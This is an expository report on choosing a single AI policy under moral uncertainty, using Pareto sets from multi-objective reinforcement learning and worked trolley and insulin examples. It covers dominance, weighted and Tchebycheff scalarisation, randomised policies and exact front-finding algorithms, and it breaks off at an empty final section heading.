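# Choosing one policy under moral uncertainty: Pareto sets and the aggregation of ethical theories

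## What does it mean to choose one policy for several ethical theories?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral principles are correct, rather than about the facts. A morally uncertain person finds more than one ethical theory credible, but can take only one action when the theories conflict. Designers of a machine that must act on moral judgements face the same difficulty, either because they are unsure themselves or because the people the machine serves disagree.

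Catholic theologians were already arguing over this problem in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The question came up again in the late twentieth century, and sustained work on it dates from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). It has since arisen in artificial intelligence, and Szabo and Modgil (2026) describe one way this happens in *Accounting for Context*. Researchers collect people's judgements about moral cases, infer from each person's judgements a reward function (a rule that scores what an agent does), and then have to combine these functions into a single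 one for the agent to follow.

### Uncertainty about morals and uncertainty about facts

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case. Her uncertainty is moral, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, or therefore whether it would be permissible to buy the meal. If she were sure of her obligations but unsure whether the nets would reach the children, her uncertainty would be factual.

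Many real cases involve both factual and moral uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, with time to deal with only one of two rooms. One room holds an unconscious patient and the other holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. How long the blockade will last is a factual question. Whether to rescue the person in immediate danger or save the larger expected number is a moral one. Szabo and Modgil propose lowering the robot's confidence in utilitarianism for any action whose consequences it cannot predict well, which blurs the useful distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. The definitions below instead treat poor predictions as a problem within the utilitarian calculation and keep confidence in the theory separate.

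An agent's credence in a theory is the probability it gives to that theory, and its credences over all the theories sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as exact numbers for convenience, but think their arguments would also hold for less precise credences. For a machine, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest basing the credences on the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected.

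Under each ethical theory, an option has some degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Under a utilitarian theory, an option is more choiceworthy the more overall well-being it produces. A deontological theory is based on duties and prohibitions, so an option may be less choiceworthy because it involves lying or killing, regardless of the good it does.

Some philosophers deny that people need to take moral uncertainty into account when they choose. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their moral beliefs. Brian Weatherson argues that acting on one's moral beliefs as such shows a fetish for rightness rather than concern for the things that matter. Elizabeth Harman objects that the opposing view would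 make moral ignorance an excuse. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example. Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral importance, but that it might. Because she sees a possible moral objection to the foie gras and none to the risotto, ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter. The example is persuasive, but it does not show how to choose when theories conflict, because neither of the views Jane considers favors the foie gras. Externalism is still of little practical use to a designer who does not know which theory is true.

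### From single acts to policies

Unlike Alice, who makes one choice, a robot makes thousands, and its early choices affect which ones it will face later. Its designers therefore choose a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the robot may reach.

The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for every such step. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, often with later rewards discounted. An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest value.

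Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, model an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. His next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some insulin in her house, but he does not have permission to take it. Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so he survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death is scored at −10, the expected score is −5 for stealing at once, −8 for waiting an hour and then stealing if still alive, and −8.4 for never stealing, so a planner using only this score would have Hal steal at once.

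Now add a theory on which theft is wrong and deaths that nobody intends do not count. Suppose it scores a theft at −1 and everything else at 0. Stealing at once then gets −1, waiting an hour first gets −0.4 (since Hal lives to commit the theft only four times in ten), and never stealing gets 0. Each policy now has two scores:

- steal at once: (−5, −1)
- wait an hour, then steal: (−8, −0.4)
- never steal: (−8.4, 0)

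Such a list, with one score from each theory, is the policy's value vector. Ecoffet and Lehman set up the general case in this manner. They drop the single reward function and give each theory i a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ, which scores every step from a state s by an action a to a next state. By theory i's standard, a policy π is then worth

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where E is the expectation over everything that might happen under π, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With one theory this is an ordinary Markov decision process. With two or more, the planner's instruction to find the policy with the highest value no longer picks anything out, unless one policy happens to come top by every theory. Kolker and colleagues work with a still more general model, in which a theory need not use numbers at all and the designers rank the theories in order of priority where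 Ecoffet and Lehman would assign credences.

### The double trolley case

A small example from Ecoffet and Lehman is enough to compare methods. It extends the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him, throw a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it hits two people, or do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman vary the number of people on the main track, and ten is the largest number they use in training.

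| Theory | Credence | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.6 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | 0.4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian row counts the people harmed. The deontological row counts only harm that the agent causes, and it puts more weight on the push than on the switch. This follows the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's injury as a means is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. So Push has the value vector (−1, −4), Switch has (−2, −1) and Nothing has (−10, 0). Each theory's best option is the other's worst, and Switch is second under both. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent moves about a grid one square at a time, so each option takes a series of moves and can stand for a policy. The report applies every method below to this case, using the same scores and credences.

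### What a theory supplies

Some numbers in the table mean more than others, depending on how much structure the theory behind them has. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish four types, which the deontological row can illustrate.

| Type of theory | What it supplies | Changes that leave the theory the same | The row −4, −1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ranking | An order for some pairs of options, none for others | No single list of numbers represents it | Push may rank below Nothing, with Switch unranked against both |
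| Full ranking (ordinal) | An order for all options | Any change that keeps the order | −100, −99, 0 is the same theory |
| Interval scale | Ratios of differences between options | Multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | −35, −5, 5 is the same theory |
| Ratio scale | Ratios of differences and a fixed zero | Multiplying by a positive number | −40, −10, 0 is the same theory |

On an interval scale, we can say that the step from Push up to Switch is three times the step from Switch up to Nothing, because this is true of both −4, −1, 0 and −35, −5, 5. To say that Push is four times as bad as Switch, we need a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero. Neither statement is meaningful for an ordinal theory.

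One way to derive an interval scale from a theory is to look at how it ranks gambles. Suppose a deontologist is indifferent between Switch for certain and a lottery with a one-in-four chance of Push and a three-in-four chance of Nothing. Then Switch must lie a quarter of the way from Nothing to Push, just as −1 lies a quarter of the way from 0 to −4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any ranking of gambles that meets certain consistency conditions can be represented on an interval scale in this way. Ecoffet and Lehman rely on that result to treat every theory as having an interval scale, though they concede that some theories look more naturally ordinal.

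The −4 in the table is a modelling choice, and a method that depends on its exact size will be arbitrary to the extent that the number is. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and Kant does not say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Commonsense morality recognises that some wrongs are worse than others but rarely puts a ratio on them. A deontologist who holds an absolute prohibition might also reject the lottery above, on the ground that no chance of Nothing makes up for any chance of Push.

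### What can be compared between theories

Even if each theory has a valid interval scale, the scales don't establish how one theory's units compare with the other's. Switch beats Nothing by 8 on the utilitarian row, and Nothing beats Switch by 1 on the deontological row, but this doesn't mean that the utilitarian has more at stake between these two options. The utilitarian unit is a person harmed, and the deontological unit is something else. The deontological row would still represent the same theory if every number in it were multiplied by ten.

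An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a difference between options on one theory is larger than a difference between options on another. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when such claims make sense, that is, when there is an exchange rate between the units of their scales. If one deontological unit equals one utilitarian unit, the utilitarian difference between Switch and Nothing is eight times the deontological one. If it equals ten utilitarian units, the deontological difference is larger. Two theories are level-comparable when an option's position on one theory can be compared with an option's position on the other, for instance when we can say that Push is worse by deontological standards than Nothing is by utilitarian ones. If theories are fully comparable, every comparison that is possible within each theory is also possible between them. Incomparable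 theories allow neither unit nor level comparisons.

The two classifications interact, because ordinal theories have no units and so cannot be unit-comparable, although their levels might still be comparable. MacAskill and colleagues discuss three combinations at length: interval scales with comparable units, interval scales with nothing comparable, and rankings with nothing comparable. They look for a separate rule for each. An agent may face several combinations at once, such as two versions of utilitarianism that share a unit alongside a deontological theory that gives only a ranking.

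### A set of policies or a single choice

Computer scientists have an established way of handling scores that they cannot reduce to one number. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate power, avoid shortages of irrigation water and keep the risk of flooding low. Each policy has a vector of scores, one for each objective. These vectors only partially order the policies, so nobody can identify the best one without more information about priorities. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that designers can either supply a utility function that turns each vector into a single number or, if they don't know the function, compute a set of policies that are each best under some possible utility function. The broadest such set is the Pareto set,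 which contains every policy for which no alternative does better on one score without doing worse on another. In the reservoir case, a council or government could then choose a policy from the set. Hayes and colleagues see leaving this choice open as a merit, because engineers who fix the priorities in advance make trade-offs for other people and have to guess at the results.

Philosophers of moral uncertainty mostly want a rule that selects one option. The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average of an option's choiceworthiness across theories. Such rules always or nearly always require credences, and this one also requires an exchange rate between theories. A Pareto set requires neither. Ecoffet and Lehman turned to this literature because multi-objective learning finds the efficient trade-offs but does not determine which one to deploy. A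 robot in a burning hospital, for example, cannot ask a council to choose from a set of policies.

### Rival theories and plural objectives

A theory and an objective are interchangeable in the notation, since each contributes one score to the vector. But irrigation and flood safety both matter to the same people at the same time, whereas utilitarianism and deontology are rivals, and at most one of them is true. Ecoffet and Lehman mention this as a difference between their model and the multi-objective one.

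Believing in several independent values does not by itself make someone morally uncertain. Value pluralism is the view that there are several distinct moral values which do not reduce to a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes it from the idea that all value systems are equally true. W. D. Ross, for example, held that there are several basic duties with nothing in common. He could have been entirely certain of this, and his view would then be one theory with many objectives.

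A weight of 0.6 on irrigation measures how much irrigation matters, while a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism measures how likely the theory is to be true, so a good argument against utilitarianism should lower it. The difference also affects whether the agent has reason to regret a correct choice. Pluralists such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams hold that such regret can be reasonable, because the rejected option had a value that the chosen one lacked. If the agent pushes the man and utilitarianism is true, there is no such reason for regret, because the −4 was a score on a false theory.

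Szabo and Modgil's usual reading of credences falls somewhere between the two. They treat a credence mainly as a proxy for the share of people who endorse a theory, and only secondarily as one person's confidence in it. On that reading, the 0.6 and 0.4 in the trolley case are the shares of a population that endorse each theory. A group might then claim a fair share of influence over the machine whether or not its theory is true. That claim is about how to treat people, and the probability that they are right doesn't support it.

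## What is a Pareto set of policies, and how is it computed?

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as a Markov decision process in which each reward is a list with one entry per objective. Ecoffet and Lehman's model fits this definition, with ethical theories as the objectives, and Kolker and colleagues also build their moral planner on such a process.

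One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well by every theory and better by at least one. In symbols, π′ dominates π when

Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every theory i, and Vⱼ(π′) > Vⱼ(π) for some theory j.

The Pareto set contains every policy that no available policy dominates, and the value vectors of those policies make up the Pareto front.

All three options in the double trolley case belong to the Pareto set because the two theories rank them in opposite orders, so dominance can't decide between them. Suppose the agent could also consult a supervisor before throwing the switch, but a third person would wander onto the side track in the meantime. If this option scores (−3, −1.5), Switch dominates it, because Switch scores (−2, −1), which is higher under both theories. An agent that gives credence only to these two theories then has no reason to consult the supervisor.

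### Policies that no weighted sum selects

A simple way to find undominated policies is to weight each theory's score and maximise the sum. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this is by far the most popular way to reduce several objectives to one. Let w be the weight on the utilitarian score and 1 − w the weight on the deontological score.

| Option | Value vector | Weighted sum | Best when |
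|---|---|---|---|
| Push | (−1, −4) | 3w − 4 | w is above 3/4 |
| Switch | (−2, −1) | −w − 1 | w is between 1/9 and 3/4 |
| Nothing | (−10, 0) | −10w | w is below 1/9 |

If both weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is undominated, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But an undominated policy may not win under any weighting. For example, we could replace Switch with an option that scores (−2, −3.8), perhaps because the deontologist thinks it nearly as bad as pushing the man. The new option is still undominated, because Push has a lower deontological score and Nothing has a lower utilitarian one. But its weighted sum is 1.8w − 3.8, which is higher than Push's only if w is below 1/6 and higher than Nothing's only if w is above about 0.32, so no weighting selects it.

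The reason can be seen on a graph with the utilitarian score on one axis and the deontological score on the other. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last option. The replacement sits in a dent between Push and Nothing, so the last option the line touches is one of those two, whatever its slope. A front with a dent like this is called non-convex.

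Hal's insulin case also has a dent. Waiting an hour and then stealing scores (−8, −0.4), stealing at once scores (−5, −1), and never stealing scores (−8.4, 0). None of the three dominates another, but no weight on deaths makes waiting the best option, because the weight would have to be below 1/6 for waiting to beat stealing at once and above 1/2 for it to beat never stealing.

People can have good reason to want an option in a dent. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no pair of prices makes it the most valuable site. A planner that uses only weighted sums would never show the owner that option.

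### What randomising adds

A lottery can do better than the replacement option. If the agent chooses Nothing with probability 1/9 and Push with probability 8/9, the expected utilitarian score is (1/9)(−10) + (8/9)(−1) = −2, and the expected deontological score is (8/9)(−4), or about −3.56. So the lottery dominates the replacement option, which scores (−2, −3.8). In the insulin case, a 0.4 chance of stealing at once and a 0.6 chance of never stealing gives (−7.04, −0.4), which dominates waiting.

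A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its value vector is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each one. So if two value vectors are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is too. This makes the set of attainable value vectors convex, so its Pareto front never curves inward.

Once the attainable set is convex, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the theories' scores. Take an undominated vector v and consider all the vectors that every theory scores higher than v. These better vectors also form a convex set, and none of them is attainable because v is undominated. A straight line (or a plane or its equivalent with more theories) can always be drawn between two convex sets that do not overlap. This line passes through v, and every attainable vector lies on it or on the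 side away from the better vectors, so v maximises the weighted sum whose weights match the line's slope. None of the weights can be negative, because the set of better vectors extends upwards without limit on every theory's scale. This result is closely related to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives weighted sums from unanimity.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, the attainable set is a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners are the value vectors of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same when policies are scored by their long-run averages. The proof uses the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. These shares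 must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves. Both conditions are linear, so the possible shares form a polytope. Each theory's average score is a linear function of the shares, so the attainable scores form a polytope too.

The agent can get the same value vector by randomising within states instead of drawing a whole policy at the start. On an edge of the polytope, it has to randomise in only one state. Luo and Pappas show that, with K theories, any scoring rule that always prefers a dominating policy has an optimum that mixes at most K deterministic policies.

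Hayes and colleagues point out that the Pareto set often contains infinitely many policies when randomisation is allowed, but planners can build all the value vectors they need from a finite list of deterministic policies. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the full Pareto set only when policies must be deterministic and the person choosing may care about something other than a weighted sum. This may be common in ethics, because there are moral reasons to rule out randomisation.

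### Is it acceptable to randomise over moral choices?

Several researchers give reasons to prefer deterministic policies. Roijers and colleagues note that deciding a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of a hydroelectric plant whose operator would not want a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir, even if it were optimal, because of the danger to nearby towns. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adds accountability and ease of interpretation.

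The reservoir example seems to be an objection to risk more than to randomising, because a deterministic policy can also carry a chance of disaster, and the operator should dislike that just as much. The medical example is harder to answer. If a robot pushes the man after a random draw, its designers can explain why it held a lottery, but they cannot give a moral reason why it pushed him rather than doing nothing.

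It is also questionable whether the lottery is better by both theories, since it dominates (−2, −3.8) only in expected scores. After the draw, the agent has either pushed the man, at (−1, −4), or done nothing, at (−10, 0), and neither outcome dominates (−2, −3.8). If the deontological scores come from how the theory ranks gambles, then the theory ranks the lottery higher by construction, but the lottery's expected score of −3.56 misrepresents a deontologist whose absolute prohibition rules out such gambles. Planners who doubt that expected scores capture everything can compare full distributions of outcomes, an approach that *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) develops.

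Refusing to randomise has a drawback, though. In the insulin case, the lottery involves the same expected theft as waiting an hour, but about 0.1 fewer expected deaths. Designers who ban lotteries and have Hal wait accept the higher expected number of deaths to have a policy they can explain.

When a choice recurs, alternating between actions can replace a coin flip. Roijers and colleagues adapt D. J. White's 1982 example, which has one state and three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Planners who insist on deterministic policies should therefore consider ones that depend on time or history as well as the current state, though this doesn't help when the choice arises only once, as with a single runaway trolley.

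### Solving for one weighting at a time

One family of algorithms reduces the problem to a series of ordinary ones:

1. Choose a weight for each theory.
2. Turn each reward vector into a single reward by taking its weighted sum.
3. Solve the resulting Markov decision process and record the value vector of the best policy.
4. Choose new weights and repeat.

Step 2 allows standard solvers to work unchanged because the weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums. Step 4 is harder because there are infinitely many weightings, and a fixed grid can miss a policy that is best only in a narrow range of weightings. An algorithm called Optimistic Linear Support addresses this by choosing the weighting at which an undiscovered policy could improve most on those already found.

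In the double trolley case, solving at w = 1 gives Push and solving at w = 0 gives Nothing. Their weighted sums are equal at w = 4/13, where a new policy could improve the sum the most. Solving at this weight finds Switch, with a sum of −1.31 against −3.08 for the other two. Switch ties with Nothing at w = 1/9 and with Push at w = 3/4. Solving at these weights finds nothing better, so the search ends with all three options. If Switch scored (−2, −3.8), its sum at w = 4/13 would be about −3.25, and the search would stop without finding it.

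In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify another weakness: even with randomised policies, the weights can give poor control over the result. Every w between 1/9 and 3/4 selects Switch, and a w just above 3/4 selects Push. At exactly 3/4, Switch, Push and all lotteries between them tie, so adjusting w cannot single out a particular lottery.

Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal score on each theory, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. In the altered trolley case, with (−1, 0) as the ideal and weights of one half, the largest weighted shortfall is 2 for Push, 4.5 for Nothing and 1.9 for the replacement option. The method therefore selects the replacement option, which no weighted sum can select. Varying the weights reaches every undominated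 policy, deterministic or randomised. It may also return weakly optimal policies, which no other policy beats on every theory at once but which another policy may still dominate. However, the score of a whole policy is no longer the sum of the scores for its steps, so standard dynamic programming does not apply.

### Backups that carry sets of vectors

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary Markov decision process by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. White's 1982 method computes a set of vectors for each state instead of a single value. For each action, it takes every combination of one vector per possible next state and adds the discounted average of each combination to the immediate reward vector. It then pools the results for all actions and deletes the dominated ones.

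To work through one backup by hand, suppose that just before the double trolley choice, the agent can break into a locked cabin and pull an emergency brake that works half the time. The break-in scores (0, −1). If the brake works, nobody is harmed and the rest of the episode scores (0, 0). If the brake fails or the agent doesn't pull it, the agent faces the usual three options. Without discounting, pulling the brake, then throwing the switch if the brake fails, scores (0, −1) + ½(0, 0) + ½(−2, −1) = (−1, −1.5).

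| First action | If the trolley is still moving | Value vector | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave brake | Push | (−1, −4) | No: brake, then Push is better on both scores |
| Leave brake | Switch | (−2, −1) | Yes |
| Leave brake | Nothing | (−10, 0) | Yes |
| Pull brake | Push | (−0.5, −3) | Yes |
| Pull brake | Switch | (−1, −1.5) | Yes |
| Pull brake | Nothing | (−5, −1) | No: leave brake, then Switch dominates it |

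The earlier state has four undominated vectors and the later one has three. An action that could lead to either state would produce twelve combinations, because a policy can choose separately in each. Li and colleagues note that the number of candidate policies in methods like this grows exponentially with the time horizon. White thought a moderate number of backups would give an acceptable approximation, but Roijers and colleagues judge the method feasible only for small problems.

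Planners can delete more vectors to keep the sets smaller. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008, also deletes every vector that isn't the best under any weighted sum. It would keep all four vectors above. Other methods keep only one vector from any group whose members differ by less than a set tolerance.

In 1980, White and Kim took a different approach, treating the multi-objective problem as one in which only one objective is true and the agent cannot observe which. The agent's probabilities for the objectives act as the weights, and they never change. Over a finite horizon, solving this problem for every possible set of probabilities is the same as solving the original for every weighting. If the probabilities are credences in ethical theories, this is nearly Ecoffet and Lehman's model. But the agent averages scores across objectives, so applying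 the method to moral uncertainty assumes that all the theories use the same unit.

### Exact methods

Recent algorithms use the geometry of the front. Li and colleagues prove that two neighbouring corners of the polytope almost always represent policies that prescribe the same action in every state but one. Their algorithm first solves a single weighted problem to find one corner of the front. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that corner's policy in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and works out which faces connecting the rest to the starting corner belong to the front. It puts the new corners in a queue, repeats the procedure for each, and stops when the queue is empty.

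With S states and A actions, the algorithm checks only S(A − 1) policies at each corner, out of A to the power S deterministic policies. For 8 states and 7 actions, that is 48 policies per corner out of more than five million. In tests with three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, the algorithm recovered every face of the true front. Optimistic Linear Support finds only the corners, and must solve a new planning problem for each weighting it tries. Joining adjacent corners with straight lines completes the front when there are two theories, but with three or more, some faces next to an undominated corner may contain dominated points, so the corners alone are not enough.

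This method relies on randomised policies to fill in the faces. For deterministic policies, Röpke and colleagues offer Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which can find policies in dents in the front. It first maximises and minimises each theory's score separately to get a box that must contain the whole front. It then picks a point in the box and uses a solver to look for a policy that scores higher than this point on every theory. If the solver finds one, the algorithm records it and rules out the region it dominates and the region that is better than it on every score. If there is no such policy, the algorithm rules out everything that scores higher than the point on every theory.

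In the altered trolley case, the box runs from (−10, −4) to (−1, 0), and the algorithm already has Push and Nothing from the first step. Only the replacement option, at (−2, −3.8), is better than (−10, −4) on both scores, so the first query finds it. Two more queries show that nothing else remains. Röpke and colleagues prove that, given a reliable solver, the algorithm gets within any chosen tolerance of the full front in finitely many steps. When the solver is a neural network that may fail, the algorithm can backtrack after detecting a mistake, but the guarantee is weaker in practice.

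### One network for every weighting

In large problems, storing a separate policy for every trade-off is infeasible. Reymond and colleagues instead used a single network that takes a desired value vector as input and selects actions to achieve it. They trained it on its own past episodes, treating the action taken in each state as the correct one for reaching the return that followed.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use weights as the input and a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation. For finite problems with randomised policies, they prove that each strictly positive weighting gives exactly one undominated value vector, and that small changes in the weights change the vector only slightly, which removes the jumps that weighted sums produce. On eight benchmark tasks, a neural version had the best average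 rank of six methods on hypervolume, the size of the region that the discovered policies dominate. Its average rank was 1.75, against 4.25 for weighted sums. Its lead on expected utility was small compared with the uncertainty, and the proof does not cover the neural version.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on recordings of simulated robots, then refined it on the best trade-offs in the data. It had a higher hypervolume than the previous best method in 11 of the 12 test settings where some weightings were left out of training. Across a wider group of 36 comparisons, the median gain in hypervolume was only about 1 percent, while the gaps between solutions on the front shrank by a median of 29 percent. These networks make it much easier to offer a decision-maker many trade-offs, but they do not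 certify that any policy is undominated. The six training environments in the study had at most three objectives each.

### Why the set grows with the number of theories

One policy dominates another only if no theory ranks them the other way, so each additional theory is another chance for disagreement. If theories ranked two policies independently and at random, without ties, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1/2 with two theories, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. Real theories agree more often than that, but dominance still becomes rarer as theories are added. Adding a theory can remove a policy from the Pareto set only if another policy had tied with it on all the earlier scores.

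Adding a theory can easily add policies to the Pareto set. Switch dominated consulting a supervisor first, but a third theory that condemns acting without authority would make consulting undominated. Reymond and colleagues warn that the number of optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Approximating the front also takes more computation. If the tolerance divides each theory's range into ten steps, Röpke and colleagues' formula gives at most 19 iterations for two theories, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. A Pareto set for ten theories may therefore take a lot of computation and exclude very few policies.

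### Why the set needs no exchange rates

Dominance compares each theory's scores only with other scores from the same theory. Multiplying the deontological row by ten therefore leaves the Pareto set unchanged, with Push still in it, but raises the weight at which Push overtakes Switch from 0.75 to about 0.97. Li and colleagues make the same point about engineering problems, where an objective with large numbers can outweigh the others in a weighted sum even when its weight is small.

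If policies must be deterministic and each option's outcome is certain, as in the double trolley case, the Pareto set depends only on how each theory ranks the options, so interval scales are unnecessary. Ordinal rankings are not enough once lotteries are allowed. The lottery between Push and Nothing dominates the replacement option when that option's deontological score is −3.8 but not when it is −1, although the ranking is the same in both cases. Uncertain outcomes raise the same problem for deterministic policies, because their value vectors are also averages.

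Approximation can also reintroduce exchange rates between theories. Röpke and colleagues' algorithm uses one tolerance for all objectives, which treats an error of 0.1 on one theory's scale as equal to an error of 0.1 on another's. Designers can avoid this by setting each tolerance as a fraction of that theory's range, but that is already a form of normalisation.

Computing the exact set doesn't require credences either, which is a serious limitation for a morally uncertain agent. A theory keeps just as many policies in the set at a credence of 0.001 as at 0.6.

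## How can one policy be picked from a Pareto set?

Push, Switch and Nothing are all undominated in the double trolley case, but the agent can do only one of them. Ecoffet and Lehman complain that multi-objective learning leaves this choice open. Choosing one takes extra information, such as a person's judgement, an exchange rate or a ranking of the theories.

### Letting a person choose

Designers can show someone the policies' value vectors and let them pick. The chooser doesn't have to state any weights, and may pick a policy in a concave part of the Pareto front, which maximizes no weighted sum of the values. But two policies with nearly the same vector can behave very differently.

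Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a simulated submarine that trades off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. They placed treasures on both sides of the starting point, so that policies next to each other on the Pareto front could head in opposite directions. They then trained an encoder that maps each policy's recorded behaviour to a point, and used it to check whether neighbours on the front also behaved similarly. On two measures where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were 0.51 and 0.47. When the treasures lay along a smooth slope instead, the scores were 0.99 and 1.00.

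The vectors were a better guide to behaviour for a simulated hopping robot with three objectives and 160 policies, where both measures were about 0.95. But one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while an adjacent policy on the Pareto front stayed upright. In the trolley case, two policies could both score (−2, −1) and hit different people, which could matter under an ethical theory that the designers had left out. Mone and colleagues flag such pairs for inspection, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is important.

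A user might instead steer a single network by entering weights. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether raising an objective's weight raises its score. They trained agents on three games with three objectives each, ran a selected agent at 30 weightings, and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score.

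| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Multiplayer battle game | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |

In Snake, giving one objective more weight tended to lower that objective's score, perhaps because of how the designers set up the rewards. Hypervolume, a standard measure for comparing these methods, did not reveal the problem. In both Snake and the battle game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than the steerable one. So when a user gives deontology more weight, a network with a high hypervolume may still score no better on deontology, or may score worse.

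### Learning from comparisons

Many people find it easier to choose between two behaviours than to state a weight. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward model to such comparisons, with one score per objective, and train a policy on it. In simulated energy-management and driving tasks, their policies did better than policies trained on the true rewards. However, the teacher judges each pair of behaviours under a given weight vector, so the method learns how to score each objective but not how to weigh the objectives against each other.

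Designers could ask people about the trade-off directly. If someone prefers Switch to both Push and Nothing, and their preferences fit a weighted sum, their utilitarian weight must be between 1/9 and 3/4. Further comparisons would narrow the range. But designers couldn't tell from the answers why someone has a particular weight. A low weight might mean the person doubts utilitarianism, or that they think a deontological unit counts for more than one person harmed.

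### Choosing the policy nearest an ideal

Another approach is the Tchebycheff method with equal weights, using the best available score under each theory as the ideal point. In the double trolley case, the ideal point is (−1, 0), and the option with the smallest number in the last column is chosen.

| Option | Utilitarian shortfall | Deontological shortfall | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 4 | 4 |
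| Switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Switch wins and seems a sensible compromise, but this result depends on how we convert between the theories' units when we compare a deontological shortfall of 4 with a utilitarian shortfall of 9. If we multiply the deontological row by ten, the larger shortfalls become 40, 10 and 9, and Nothing wins. Dividing each shortfall by the theory's range would stop such rescaling from changing the result, but we would have to justify that normalisation.

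The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we multiply the deontological row by 9.5. Nothing then beats Switch, because its larger shortfall is 9 and Switch's is 9.5. If we add a betrayal that spares everyone on the tracks and scores (0, −100), the ideal moves to (0, 0), Nothing's larger shortfall rises to 10, and Switch wins. Bargaining rules avoid the ideal point by measuring gains from a fallback outcome, but we then have to specify the fallback.

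### Ranking the theories

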